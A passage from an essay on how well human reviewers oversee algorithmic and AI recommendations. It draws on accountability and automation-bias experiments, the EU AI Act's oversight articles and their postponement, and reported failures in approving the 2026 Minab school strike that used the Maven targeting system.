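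Accountability can also make reviewers worse. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, paid 220 people in the United States to sort 50 blurred images into categories. After each answer they saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time, and a possible $5 bonus depended only on whether a randomly chosen final answer was correct. Everyone had a short video call with a researcher at the end. Half were told that the researcher would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

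Those people switched in 39.5% of rounds, compared with 44% for the others, and their final accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9% for the others. Their first answers had been just as accurate, so they lost accuracy by turning down good advice. Their only possible gain was looking less dependent on the machine to a stranger they would never meet again. In Almog's follow-up, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when an evaluator couldn't see it and 26.2% when one could.

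The two lines of research fit together reasonably well, because Skitka and colleagues held people accountable for being right, while Almog's researcher was going to look at how much they used the AI. If an agency measures its officials' vigilance by counting how often they overrule the algorithm, they may overrule it more often without being more vigilant. The agency would do better to tell officials that someone will check a sample of their decisions against the evidence, whether or not they agreed with the algorithm.

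### How often the machine is wrong

Distrusting the AI made people less accurate in Almog's experiment because the AI was much better than they were. On their own, they got fewer than half the images right. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check much less reliable suggestions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions. Among the participants they had asked about attitudes toward AI a week earlier, those who were more skeptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

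Skepticism helps a reviewer when the machine is often wrong and hurts when it is usually right. Reviewers therefore need to know how often the system errs on cases like the one they are reviewing, which can be very different from its average error rate. They may not learn this quickly from experience. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, and it made no difference to how the participants judged the rest.

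The experiment also tested the effect of making rejection take more effort. Some participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to supply the right figure. The second group rejected fewer suggestions. They let more errors through but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the first group). The effect on safety would depend on which mistake was worse. If officials have to write a page of justification to refuse but only click once to confirm, they will probably confirm more often, both rightly and wrongly. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy.

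Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A reviewer of medical advice may likewise notice when an answer names the wrong drug but miss that a correctly named drug is unsafe for the patient.

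### The argument that oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Ben Green (2022) draws a more radical conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

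The argument is that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, because they defer to bad recommendations, overrule good ones, and often can't tell which is which. Requiring their oversight therefore leaves a faulty algorithm's flaws in place while making it look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the official who signed off.

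Green argues that agencies should show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. On this view, giving reviewers more information is a poor substitute for deciding whether they should be reviewing that system at all.

There is also some good evidence that reviewers can catch a system's errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied workers in Pennsylvania who screened reports of child neglect and abuse with the help of a risk score. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could do so because they had other information about the family, which a user reviewing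 an unfamiliar command lacks.

On the other hand, Almog cites a study of bail decisions in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Judges have information the algorithm lacks, so extra information isn't always enough to improve on its decisions. Green's demand for evidence about each kind of oversight is still reasonable given these mixed results. An agency could meet it by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch, as Anthropic did. Poor performance doesn't always justify removing people, because someone who catches few errors may still be the only person who can catch a certain kind, or the only one to whom a citizen can explain that the record is wrong.

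In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes what happens to reviewers and others who operate automated systems: they absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control room indicator showed only that the command to close it had been sent, not whether it had closed. Operators who trusted the indicator made the accident worse, and much of the early blame fell on them.

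But some blamed operators are at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety operator was looking at a phone. Investigators faulted the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. They also faulted Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against inattention in people who have little to do. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The operator could have intervened in the last seconds before the crash and didn't, but the company had designed a job that people predictably do badly.

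The accountability experiments suggest that reviewers should keep some responsibility. A fair rule is that they answer for checking what they had the time, information and authority to check, and the organization answers for the rest. Reviewers should know how responsibility is divided before they sign, because if they learn it only during an investigation, it will be too late to refuse a job they couldn't do.

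### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written some of this into law. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a category that covers many of the algorithms used in hiring, credit and law enforcement. Whoever supplies such a system must make it possible for the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
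- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 adds that the organization using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 covers the system's limits and the power to refuse fairly well. It doesn't require anyone to tell overseers who will be held responsible for a mistake, or what will happen to an official who refuses often. Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself. In the experiment with two-person crews, training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow bad instructions, but no better at noticing problems that the aid had failed to report.

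When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The nurses' checks show why it matters that they do this separately. Governments can waive the requirement by law for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can be especially harmful there.

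None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending regulation entered into force on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the regulation postpones the part of the Act that contains both articles. The duties will now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

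### Approving targets in Iran

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that it was an American airstrike with two cruise missiles. The mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation by November 26, when O'Connor reviewed the case in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

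American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in little more than a month. According to DefenseScoop, the American commander in the region said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days.

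Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have exceedingly little time to check the intelligence behind a target. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, though reviewers may have had longer for each, since several people can work at once and the military had prepared lists in advance.

Accounts of what went wrong come mostly from unnamed officials. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reporting that the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and that the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. Satellite images had shown a playground, walls and separate entrances for years. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the database. EconoTimes, also citing Bloomberg, adds that Maven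 then recommended the site, that some staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the target.

A CNN report carried by KEYT describes a failure closer to the moment of approval. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, for what two of them called "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) explains that the warnings were part of the targeting platform.

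If these accounts are right, the commanders had a warning that the record was old and the authority to wait, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instrument readings. But that warning was much less informative than a note that the building was now a school. Some analysts apparently knew about the school, but this information seems not to have reached the people who approved the strike, much as the engineers' objections did not reach the managers who launched Challenger.

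The role of Claude, Anthropic's model, has not been established. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) describes Maven as using Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company didn't know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said that "a human makes the final decision", and thought that this principle had been obeyed. The Next Web points out that it is hard to be sure of this without knowing exactly how the models were used. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the final decision, but he was giving an opinion about an unpublished inquiry.

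Faster software gives reviewers more old records to approve in a day, and a human sign-off doesn't show that the reviewer could have caught a mistake. These concerns apply even if AI wasn't to blame for the strike on a school in Iran. Former officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people were at fault, and a Lawfare article blames the Defense Department. They may well be right about this strike, since an old record could have led to the same mistake without any AI, as bad information has in earlier wars.

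Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether the decision was right. The same is true of much less deadly approvals. A user who never learns which commands did damage, or an official who never hears how an appeal ended, cannot know how often their approval was a mistake.
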